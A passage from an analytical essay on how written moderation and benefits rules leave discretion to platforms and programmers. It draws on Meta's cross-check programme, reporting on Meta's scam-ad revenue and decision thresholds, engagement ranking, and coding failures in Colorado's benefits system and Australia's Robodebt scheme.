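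Facebook had this problem when it banned praise of white nationalism and white separatism after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to Díaz and Hecht-Felella, it removed only posts that explicitly called for them. A 2020 civil rights audit found that the policy missed posts that promoted the same ideology in other words. Even so, platforms have moved towards precision. Twitter's first rules, from January 2009, had fewer than 600 words, and YouTube's first policy was simply an instruction not to "cross the line". Today's much longer rulebooks are roughly what one would expect from Kaplow's account for companies with so many cases, although public and government pressure probably also contributed.

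The choice of wording also distributes power. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* takes this idea from Schauer and illustrates it with a parent who tells a child to go out and have fun, which leaves almost every decision to the child. A parent who specifies how far to go, whom to avoid and when to phone keeps most of the power. A platform can combine the two by publishing a standard and giving its reviewers a precise internal rule. The reviewers then have little to decide, users can't tell exactly what the platform forbids, and the company can change the rule without announcing it. In 2021 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed content connected with terrorist groups, but none published a list of the groups they counted as terrorist.

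### Where discretion goes when software decides

Discretion can remain after decisions are automated, even though a program applies the same instructions to everyone. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happened when Dutch public agencies automated their decisions. Before automation, officials in the student grants department estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education.

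In the mid-1960s, the department began using computers to store information and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise earlier steps, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. Later, students began to enter the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency street-level when the officials who deal with the public make the decisions, and screen-level when officials work through a computer that leaves them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the routine cases, and the staff design the system, run it or answer questions about it.

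When a program decides cases, officials no longer judge applicants in person, but somebody still has to decide what each term in the law means for the program. The designers of the student grants system built in an interpretation of the travel expenses provisions that an administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading affects every applicant it covers, not just the cases handled by one prejudiced official.

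Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that software developers had gained still more discretion since 2002. Computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens filed each year, and rules for detecting possible fraud selected the rest for officials, so software also determined where human judgment remained. In the two systems they examined most closely, even IT experts couldn't isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found instead that front-line staff keep some freedom and that computers conceal discretion rather than move it. Both accounts may be right, because officials who can't override a program can sometimes still choose what to type into it.

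The discretion that reviewers lose can reappear in several other places on a platform. Policy staff choose definitions. In 2021 Facebook disclosed that it sorted banned groups and people into three tiers and let users praise those in the lowest tier but not the highest. Engineers choose which cases are examined, since a post that no classifier flags and no user reports will probably stay up even if it breaks the rules. Budget holders choose how many reviewers there are. Some teams can grant exceptions, such as Meta's allowance for newsworthy posts that break its rules.

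Rules about sanctions also leave much open, as Meta's different strike limits for small and large advertisers suggest. Meta has one system that counts strikes for repeated minor violations and another for immediate bans. In June 2026, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, complained that Meta explained the difference between them poorly. That December, the board took up another case about disabling accounts, as it announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture.

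The sixth place where rules leave discretion is the timing of rule changes. Díaz and Hecht-Felella argue that platforms facing a high-profile case often decide on the result they want first and then announce a new rule to explain it. A company that can change its rules after a decision can make almost any decision conform. They conclude that a "veneer" of rules hides "a cascade of discretionary decisions". They relied mainly on user reports, civil society research and journalism, which are better evidence that such decisions happen than of how common they are.

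### "At our sole discretion"

Suppose Plaza's terms of service contain the clause "we may remove content at our sole discretion". There is a simple argument that this makes its other content rules empty. A rule constrains a decision-maker only if it excludes some decision. The clause allows Plaza to remove posts that its rules permit, and "may" also allows it to leave up posts that they forbid, so no decision can breach the text. Plaza conforms 100% of the time whatever it does, and no conflict case can arise, because the text never excludes the decision that would bring in more revenue. Plaza is openly playing what Hart calls scorer's discretion.

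The argument shows that Plaza can't breach its text, but the text may still affect Plaza's decisions. Its engineers and reviewers may work from the detailed rules every day, so that a new rule about knives changes which posts they remove. Such a system would pass the change test even with the clause in place.

The clause may also be narrower than it looks. A power to remove content doesn't release Plaza from a promise to reject fraudulent ads or to hear appeals. And "sole" may mean only that nobody else can decide. Plaza's decisions would then be final, which is discretion in one of Dworkin's weak senses, but its detailed rules would still determine which of them were mistakes.

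Even if the clause gives Plaza strong discretion, people rely on the other rules. A shop owner who spends $50,000 on attracting customers through Plaza has presumably checked that the site allows the shop's products. Plaza benefits from this confidence, because few sellers would invest in a site that might close their accounts at random. By publishing forty pages of rules, Plaza encouraged the owner to rely on them. Its lawyers will answer that this reliance was unreasonable because the clause warned the owner not to rely on anything, but they would have a better case if Plaza had published the clause alone.

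Publishing its rules gives Plaza another reason to follow them. Users and journalists can ask why it removed one post and not a similar one, and a bad answer will embarrass it. This pressure applies only to decisions that outsiders can see and compare, so it does little to prevent favours that Plaza grants in private.

On one view, good faith requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly and for the purpose the other party intended when granting it. Plaza would be allowed to close an account it suspects of fraud, but not one whose owner has merely insulted its chief executive. Courts differ on how far they will read such a limit into a platform's terms.

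All three replies identify real limits on Plaza, but the limits come largely from outside the text. Dworkin likewise accepted that a sergeant who may pick any five men still has to choose rationally and fairly. Reliance seems to me the wrong kind of support for a strict duty, but it does make the detailed rules relevant, because users relied on them. Good faith is less specific, since it rules out spite but an honest reviewer could still decide the fruit-stall post either way.

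### Cross-check, an exception with a secret list

Meta's cross-check programme changed how the company treated some users without changing the rules that applied to them. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* dates the programme to 2013. Meta normally removes a post when its software or reviewers find that it breaks the rules, but if the author is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while more people review it. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described the programme from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had disclosed. The documents included a confidential internal review from 2019, which Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

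Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains that a listed user's post could go through five reviews before Meta acted on it. A regional team reviewed the post after the initial finding, followed by a team with more policy expertise. That team could bring in legal, communications and public policy staff, and in rare cases the company's global leadership decided. Any reviewer after the initial finding could end the process by clearing the post, but the regional team could not remove it.

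This design favours leaving posts up. If each reviewer wrongly cleared 10% of the violating posts they saw, independently of the others, 10% of violating posts would stay up after one additional review and about 34% after four. Meta told the board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating content, because of "the perception of censorship".

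Reviews of listed users' posts also took more than five days on average, about 12 days in the United States, and 222 days in the longest case. Meta acknowledged that most views come soon after a post goes up, so a late removal often achieves little. The footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and users viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Separately from cross-check, Meta applied about a thousand "technical corrections" a day, which automatically blocked enforcement of particular rules against particular accounts.

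In 2021 Meta added a second route, in which an algorithm selects posts from any user for further review. But reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty without further review.

The board concluded that cross-check appeared to serve business concerns more directly than the human rights aims Meta had emphasised. It called Meta's statements that the same policies apply to everyone "misleading", since only a small share of content reached reviewers who could apply all the policies. Meta would not give the board the names on the list and did not show that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

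Some of the board's figures support Meta's case for further review. In early 2022, reviewers cleared about 80% of the posts they examined through the algorithmic route, all of which Meta would otherwise have penalised. The algorithm looks for likely mistakes, so this isn't the error rate of Meta's moderation in general. But the figures suggest that a second review can bring decisions closer to the stated rule, and that Meta guaranteed one mainly to people whose complaints could hurt the company.

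Meta accepted 11 of the board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five, and left one under assessment. It renamed the list-based route in April 2024 and now publishes the broad categories of users it includes. These categories include human rights defenders, politicians and high-value advertisers, whom it lists partly "to protect revenue". About 660,000 users and other entities were on the lists in October 2021. People can ask Meta to leave them off the lists, but it won't confirm whether they were ever on them.

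The programme was still running in October 2026, when Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump's policies, as the movement prepared for nationwide demonstrations. Meta's spokesman blamed an automated action "taken in error", according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why cross-check had not covered the accounts. Meta's published categories for cross-check include advocacy groups, but outsiders don't have the detailed criteria, so they can't tell whether Meta misapplied its own test or the movement failed to meet it.

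### Why some discretion is worth keeping

Meta keeps those detailed criteria private because it expects people to manipulate them. The worry is reasonable, because a precise public rule helps dishonest users avoid detection as well as helping honest users comply. If Plaza announced that it gives additional checks to accounts less than 30 days old, fraudsters would wait until day 31.

This justifies secrecy only about details that someone could exploit. A fraudster can let an account age but can't easily become a cabinet minister, so Plaza could safely announce that it gives ministers' posts a second review. Meta also refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that attackers might target them and that marking them could lead to more harmful content. That concern is stronger for a dissident than for a large advertiser, and the board had proposed letting users such as dissidents choose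 whether to be identified.

Rigid rules can also produce absurd results. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who showed convincingly that a speed sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. Bovens and Zouridis report that the automated system that followed made no provision for such reductions, and that the law no longer allowed them. They consider this rigidity arbitrary because it ignores facts that matter to the case. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which let people point out circumstances that the program doesn't cover.

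Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance is similar, protecting posts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Such an allowance would save the fruit-stall post if it reached someone with the power to apply it. At the time of the board's inquiry, cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement to reviewers with that power.

Administrative law sometimes requires officials to use discretion. When a statute gives them a power to judge individual cases, they may adopt a policy for using it, but they may not apply that policy blindly, which lawyers call fettering their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis note that under Dutch law, an official must consider in every case whether to apply a policy rule. A program that applies the policy automatically skips this step. An agency that wants to automate such a power therefore needs either a person who can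 consider exceptions or a new law that replaces the power with a fixed rule.

Plaza has no such duty, because no legislature gave it a power on condition that it use judgment. But its users still have the same interest in being heard when the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee their case. That interest supports an exception that any user can request and that Plaza has to explain, which is much less than the "sole discretion" Plaza claims.

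## How unstated objectives shape decisions made under a rule

An unstated objective is a goal that shapes decisions but does not appear in the rule. When a rule leaves a choice open, whoever makes that choice has some aim in mind. For example, Plaza's rule against fraudulent ads doesn't specify how sure the company must be before it bans an advertiser, and the people who decide that may also be thinking about next quarter's sales.

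Some unstated objectives are concealed on purpose. A commercial manager at Plaza asks the fraud team to leave a large advertiser alone and to keep the request out of email. Others are known inside the company but not disclosed outside it. Plaza's annual plan might cap how much revenue the fraud team can cost the company. Everyone on the team has read the plan, and Plaza keeps it private for the same reason it keeps its other budgets private.

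An objective can also be built into a metric. Suppose Plaza judges the fraud team by how many of its bans the company later reverses on appeal. The team can improve its figures by banning only the most obvious fraudsters, even though nobody at Plaza wants the rest to stay. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of moderation, points out an even easier way to improve such figures. Granting fewer appeals reduces the number of reversals but leaves wrongful removals in place.

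Finally, a model can learn an objective from its data. If Plaza's reviewers approved ads from large agencies with little scrutiny last year, a classifier trained on their decisions may learn to treat a large agency's name as a sign of honesty. "Objective" is a loose word here, since the program has no desires, but its decisions lean towards big customers much as they would if a manager had ordered it.

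An error differs from an unstated objective because the people responsible would want to correct it. Managers who grant a secret favour or set a revenue cap don't want to correct it, since it does what they intended. The side effects of metrics and learned patterns are harder to classify because they usually begin as accidents, so the classification depends on how Plaza responds. If its engineers discover that the classifier favours large agencies and retrain it, the bias was an error. But if they ask the sales team what retraining would cost and then leave the classifier alone, Plaza has adopted the bias as an undisclosed policy.

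Fraud can also get through because resources are scarce, even when there is no competing goal. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that an organisation can make independently from decisions that share a fixed quota, such as who gets an intensive-care bed. If Plaza's reviewers can open 200 ads a day, they will miss the 201st. Hiring more reviewers would fix that, but it wouldn't remove a secret favour or a revenue cap, or change what the metric rewards or what the classifier has learned.

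Somebody also decides how scarce the resources will be. In 2023, according to internal documents that Reuters described in articles republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, and its safety staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Meta had laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about brand rights. It had also ordered safety staff to limit their use of computing power while it spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Stone, Meta's spokesman, acknowledged the layoffs but said the company had substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads in recent years. The people handling the reports faced a real shortage, but it resulted from the company's decision about priorities.

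### How a threshold encodes a goal

Simple algebra shows how much weight a threshold gives to each kind of mistake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the reasoning, starting from the principle that a system should choose the action with the lower expected cost.

Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. Assume that the classifier is well calibrated, so that its scores can stand in for *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a ban on an honest advertiser, and let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, a fraudster who stays. A ban is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the advertiser alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Banning is cheaper when

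(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. Setting it at 95% treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. The imbalance is reversed in airport security, where missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one (Ling and Sheng, 2008, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*). If missing a bomb is 1,000 times as bad, guards should search anyone whose probability of carrying one is above about 0.1%.

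Suppose Plaza has 1,000 advertisers, each scored as 80% likely to be a fraudster. About 800 are fraudsters and 200 are honest, but the scores don't distinguish between them. In the table, each missed fraudster is one unit of loss.

| Cost of one wrongful ban | Threshold | Cost of banning all 1,000 | Cost of banning none | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 800 | Ban all |
| 4 | 80% | 800 | 800 | Equal |
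| 19 | 95% | 3,800 | 800 | Ban none |

With a 95% threshold, Plaza bans none of them and about 800 fraudsters stay, four for every honest advertiser it spares.

Plaza's staff may never have done this calculation. An engineer may have picked 95% because it sounded careful, and the ratio of 19 would then describe the effect of that choice rather than anyone's opinion. Flores and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, which was the most common measure in the 2024 papers of two of the three research conferences they surveyed. A team that maximises accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, whether or not it has thought about how they compare.

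So far only mistakes have had a cost, but a company can also lose money when it rightly bans a fraudster, because the fraudster stops paying. If that lost revenue is *R*, Ling and Sheng's general version of the formula, which allows for costs of correct decisions, gives a threshold of C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − *R*). If Plaza puts the cost of either mistake at $1,900 and ignores lost revenue, its threshold is 50%. If it also counts $1,800 in lost revenue for each fraudster it rightly bans, the threshold rises to 1,900 / 2,000, or 95%. Elkan shows that if a rightful ban costs the company more than leaving the fraudster in place, the cheapest policy is never to ban anyone, however high the score.

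An outsider who learned that Plaza bans at a 95% probability of fraud still wouldn't know why it chose that threshold. A company that ignored revenue and estimated the cost of a missed fraudster at $100 and a wrongful ban at $1,900 would set the same one.

The decision also depends on who pays for the fraud. In Elkan's example of credit card purchases, the bank is liable, so it loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase. It earns 2% by approving an honest one, loses $20 by refusing an honest one, and gains the equivalent of $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. An advertising platform has nearly the opposite incentive, because its users bear most of the losses and it keeps the advertiser's payments.

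A platform's target for overall harmfulness can also change the threshold for removing a post. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates a moderation program that starts with a removal threshold of 0.7. The program lowers the threshold when harmfulness across the platform rises above a reference level and raises it when harmfulness falls below that level. The same post could therefore stay up when overall harmfulness is low and be removed when it is high, without any change to the written rule.

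### What Meta's internal documents describe

Internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025 describe several of these mechanisms. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to provide a corrected one.

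Under its 95% policy, Meta raised prices for Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, instead of banning it, after finding in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company. A surcharge spares honest advertisers who merely look suspicious from a ban. It also earns Meta more from each scam ad that still wins an auction, but Stone said total ad revenue fell slightly in tests, which is evidence against profit being the main purpose.

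The clearest sign of a revenue objective is a limit on the team that vetted suspect advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, the team could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during the first half of that year. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. If staff treated it as a hard limit, they could have removed less than 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion in higher-risk scam ads that Meta was selling every six months, or more if other advertisers bought the vacated space and reduced Meta's loss.

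The limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ones that Meta blocked by mistake, so it included both *R* and C_FP from the formula. A company concerned only about honest advertisers would have capped only the mistaken blocks.

Reuters reported no specific reply from Meta about its more generous strike limits for large advertisers. A business that runs 100,000 ads will attract more false flags than one that runs 50, so a higher limit isn't suspicious in itself. But Meta could have accounted for this by basing the limit on the share of an advertiser's ads that it flagged. One employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters pointed them out.

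Other goals can influence what a rule covers as well as how strictly a company enforces it. The 77% of the Singapore police's examples that fell outside Meta's policies included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as major technology companies. Meta's staff also found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies "would not flag this account". Stone said that Meta removed those ads for other reasons. Narrow wording can protect honest businesses, since an 80% discount on designer clothes, another of the Singapore examples, is occasionally real. A gap in the rules for people impersonating a prime minister seems less likely to protect honest advertisers.

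The reporting on China shows that enforcement can change a lot while a rule stays the same. Meta sold more than $18 billion of ads to Chinese businesses in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of that money came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to an internal document, Meta asked the team to pause following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

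Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded but told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. He added that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months. In February 2025, managers gave up on bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone attributed this to a focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, was more critical. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that there are ways to lower such rates, including dropping the worst partners.

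The figures so far fit a temporary project that lapsed about as well as they fit a decision to protect revenue. A conflict case from May 2025 is harder to explain as a lapsed project, because an employee wrote down the reason for the decision. Staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of violating ads in a month, and one asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and wanted to confirm first that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

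Meta's work on its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, comes closest to deliberate concealment. In 2024 Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well it dealt with scams. Its staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair answer for those ads, and each deletion followed the stated rule. But staff chose their searches to make Meta look good to regulators, and the exercise did nothing about scams that regulators were unlikely to look up.

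Meta's broader defence is that its efforts are working. In November 2025, Stone reported that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months. In December 2026, after the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from such ads, a spokesperson quoted in CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* said Meta had removed more than 159 million of them in a year, 92% before anyone reported them. The number of removals depends on how many scammers try as well as on Meta's effort, so it is weak evidence either way. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much credit Meta should get for a fall in reports when it was failing to act on so many valid ones. The ignored reports concerned messages, not ads, but people who get no response to one kind of report may well stop filing the other. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* likewise warns that a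 falling number of confirmed reports is never an improvement by itself.

### Whether a rule constrains when another goal sets its threshold

If revenue determines how sure Plaza must be before it acts, one might conclude that its fraud rule does no work at all. The argument goes like this:

1. The rule "no fraudulent ads" doesn't fix how probable fraud must be before Plaza acts.
2. Plaza's software can't decide any case until someone fixes that probability.
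3. Plaza's managers set it wherever profit is highest.
4. They can therefore keep almost any fraudster by raising the threshold, without changing a word of the rule.
5. So the rule is compatible with whatever outcome the managers prefer.
6. A rule that is compatible with every preferred outcome excludes nothing, and so does not constrain.

The first two premises hold for any system that acts on probabilities under a rule that names no figure. The argument goes wrong in the step from 4 to 5, because a threshold gives managers much less freedom than the argument implies. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a different estimated probability of fraud. There are 2^1000 possible sets of advertisers to ban, a number with 302 digits. If Plaza's managers can choose only a single threshold, they have to ban advertisers in order from the highest estimate down, which leaves 1,001 possible sets, from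 nobody to everybody. They can't ban a critic whose estimate is 3% and keep a friend whose estimate is 97%.

That reply depends on everyone facing the same threshold. If Plaza sets one threshold for 500 large spenders and another for the other 500, it can choose among 501 × 501, or 251,001, sets of advertisers to ban. With a separate threshold for each advertiser, it can ban whomever it likes. Strike limits that rise with spending can therefore weaken a rule more than a high threshold that applies to everyone. And if Plaza would have built the same classifier anyway to avoid paying refunds, the published rule isn't what narrows its options.

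Premise 3 also leaves out a respectable reason for a high threshold, which is that wrongful bans hurt people. A shop that finds most of its customers through Plaza might not survive one. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's content filters would require "much higher confidence" before taking posts down, and acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Zuckerberg gave the reason for the change when he announced it, so reducing wrongful removals was no longer an unstated objective.

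A ban on fraudulent ads implies that other ads may run, so protecting honest advertisers is arguably part of the rule's purpose. A 95% threshold could then follow entirely from that purpose. But suppose fraudsters paid less and wrongful bans did as much harm as before. If Plaza would then lower the threshold, the fraudsters' payments were part of the reason for it. Outsiders usually can't test this, but Meta's guardrail is evidence of how Meta would respond, because the loss of a scammer's payments counted as a cost under it.

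Concern for honest advertisers also does not justify doing nothing below the threshold for a ban. A ratio of 19 to 1 may suit a ban that could end a business, but a milder measure calls for a lower threshold. Suppose an identity check does $20 of harm to an honest advertiser and prevents $180 of harm when the advertiser is a fraudster. The threshold for a check is then 20 / 200, or 10%, so all 1,000 advertisers scored at 80% would have to take one.

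Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified ones could cost up to another 4.8% of revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024. According to the documents, it decided to adopt universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet", that it worked best alongside other measures, and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from verified advertisers. Meta wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. Meeting that target will bring more advertisers under a check much less drastic than a ban, but those behind the remaining 10% of revenue may well include many who most need checking.

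### Ranking and the engagement objective

Platforms that rank posts often have a published policy on what to demote and a separate objective of increasing engagement, meaning clicks, comments and time spent. Suppose Plaza publishes the sentence "we reduce the spread of misleading posts". Its engineers might apply it like this:

rank score = predicted engagement − *w* × probability that the post is misleading.

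A misleading post has a predicted engagement of 10 and an 80% probability of being misleading. An honest post has a predicted engagement of 6 and no chance of being misleading. If *w* is 3, the misleading post scores 7.6 and still ranks first. If *w* is 6, it scores 5.2 and ranks below the honest one. Plaza's sentence is true either way, because the policy lowers the misleading post's score in both cases. The weight *w* determines how strict the policy is, as a threshold does in a ban, but the published policy does not specify it. Even a *w* of 3 would change some rankings, since a misleading post with a predicted engagement of 8 and the same probability of being misleading would score 5.6 and rank below the honest one.

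A platform that tells users it shows them what they are likely to click on has stated that its objective is engagement. If it promises "what matters to you" but its program measures clicks, that objective is unstated, because a click is only a rough sign that something matters to the user. Regulators have started to examine these systems, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) includes highly personalised recommendations among the features at issue.

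According to the Meta documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the ad system is designed to match ads to people's interests. An advertiser with a 90% probability of fraud falls below the threshold for a ban, so its ads stay in the auction. The system may then deliver those ads to people who have already clicked on scams, even if nobody at Meta intends it.

A company's pursuit of engagement can also influence its internal guidelines. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's standards for its chatbots allowed romantic role-play with children. Current and former employees said the policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, and two people said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the complaint. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were erroneous and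 inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta deleted them after Reuters asked about them.

Ad delivery systems can undo part of what a rule achieves. When Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers, scam ads there declined, but Meta's algorithms showed the blocked advertisers' ads more often to users in other countries. In March 2025, staff wrote that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that "this would go for harm as well". A program that spends an advertiser's budget wherever the ads are still allowed will shift ads this way without being instructed to. But once Meta's staff had described the effect in writing, leaving it in place was a deliberate choice by the company.

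## Turning written rules into code, classifiers and instructions for language models

Even an organisation with no hidden goals has to put its rule into a form a machine can use, and the rule can change in the process. Programmers can write the rule as code, or engineers can train a classifier on cases that people have already decided. More recently, organisations have begun to give the text of the rule to a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing that can take instructions in ordinary English. Each method loses something different, so a check that would expose a mistake in code may miss the same mistake in a classifier.

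### Code that applies the wrong rule to everyone

Like Idaho's budget formula, benefits systems in Colorado and Australia applied their code consistently but departed from the law.

In September 2004, Colorado began using a single computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, and that it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and payments. It refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, which violated Colorado law, and it made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars.

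Citron attributes such errors partly to programmers who know little about benefits policy and prefer yes-or-no questions, which are easier to code. Citron also objects that Colorado's programmers made hundreds of new rules, probably without realising it, and did not announce them or let the public comment, as an agency normally must.

The program treats all cancer patients alike, so people can find this kind of mistake only by comparing the program with the statute. The mistake is then fairly easy to trace and correct, because the same few lines of code cause it every time.

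Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, also applied a rule that differed from the law. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If that figure was higher than what they had reported, and they couldn't produce payslips, sometimes years old, the government claimed a debt.

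Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person has no earnings while on benefits, so they correctly receive the full A$600. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly, giving an income of A$1,000 a fortnight and a calculated entitlement of only A$200. The program then claims back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total.

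A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, yet the proposal to cabinet said no change in the law was needed. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so testing it on people with steady pay would not have revealed the problem. The false debts fell on people with irregular earnings, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

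### Room for interpretation, and the "rules as code" reply

Better programming would have prevented Colorado's errors, but it would not solve the problem Diver describes in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. Lawmakers enact a legal rule knowing that they can't settle its meaning for all time, and people have to interpret it in light of the circumstances when they apply it. Code that executes itself changes someone's situation before anyone has done that interpretation. Diver contrasts legality, in which citizens have some part in making rules and can contest how officials apply them, with legalism, in which laws are just commands to follow. Robodebt recipients could dispute the figures by sending in payslips, but they had to go to a tribunal to argue that averaging itself was unlawful.

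This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A benefit rate of A$600 needs little interpretation. But "reasonable efforts to find work" has what Hart called open texture, and a programmer who turns it into "at least eight applications a month" settles a question that the legislature left open.

Supporters of "rules as code" reply that governments could write the code themselves, and do it in public. Diver reports that an OECD working paper by Mohun and Roberts defines rules as code as drafting laws and policies in languages that computers can use. Some supporters want drafters to write the code and the ordinary text together, so that each influences the other. A drafter who has to code the phrase "lives with a partner or has children and is unemployed" will notice that it has two meanings, and can fix it before anyone votes on it. Waddington, another supporter whom Diver quotes,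 doubts that the movement is about automating legal decisions, and thinks the coding should be traceable to the legislation and add no assumptions about procedure.

Both scandals would have been harder to sustain under such a system. A lawyer in Colorado could have looked up which statute set the income limit for cancer patients and found that none did. In Australia, a published line of code dividing annual income by 26 would have been hard to reconcile with a law that assessed income by the fortnight. The reply is less effective against Diver's own concern that people may treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate even when it isn't. An official calculator gives them even less reason to check the legal text.

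Language models can now do some of the translating. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a law as formal rules, people check the draft, and a separate engine applies it. The engine matched the coded rules in all 225 test scenarios, but any engine that executes coded rules is bound to match them, even if the rules are wrong, as 900 of Colorado's were. In a more informative test, on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal reasoning tasks, the engine was more accurate than three leading language models. All three researchers work for Aethis, the company that makes the engine.

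### A classifier's rule comes from its labels

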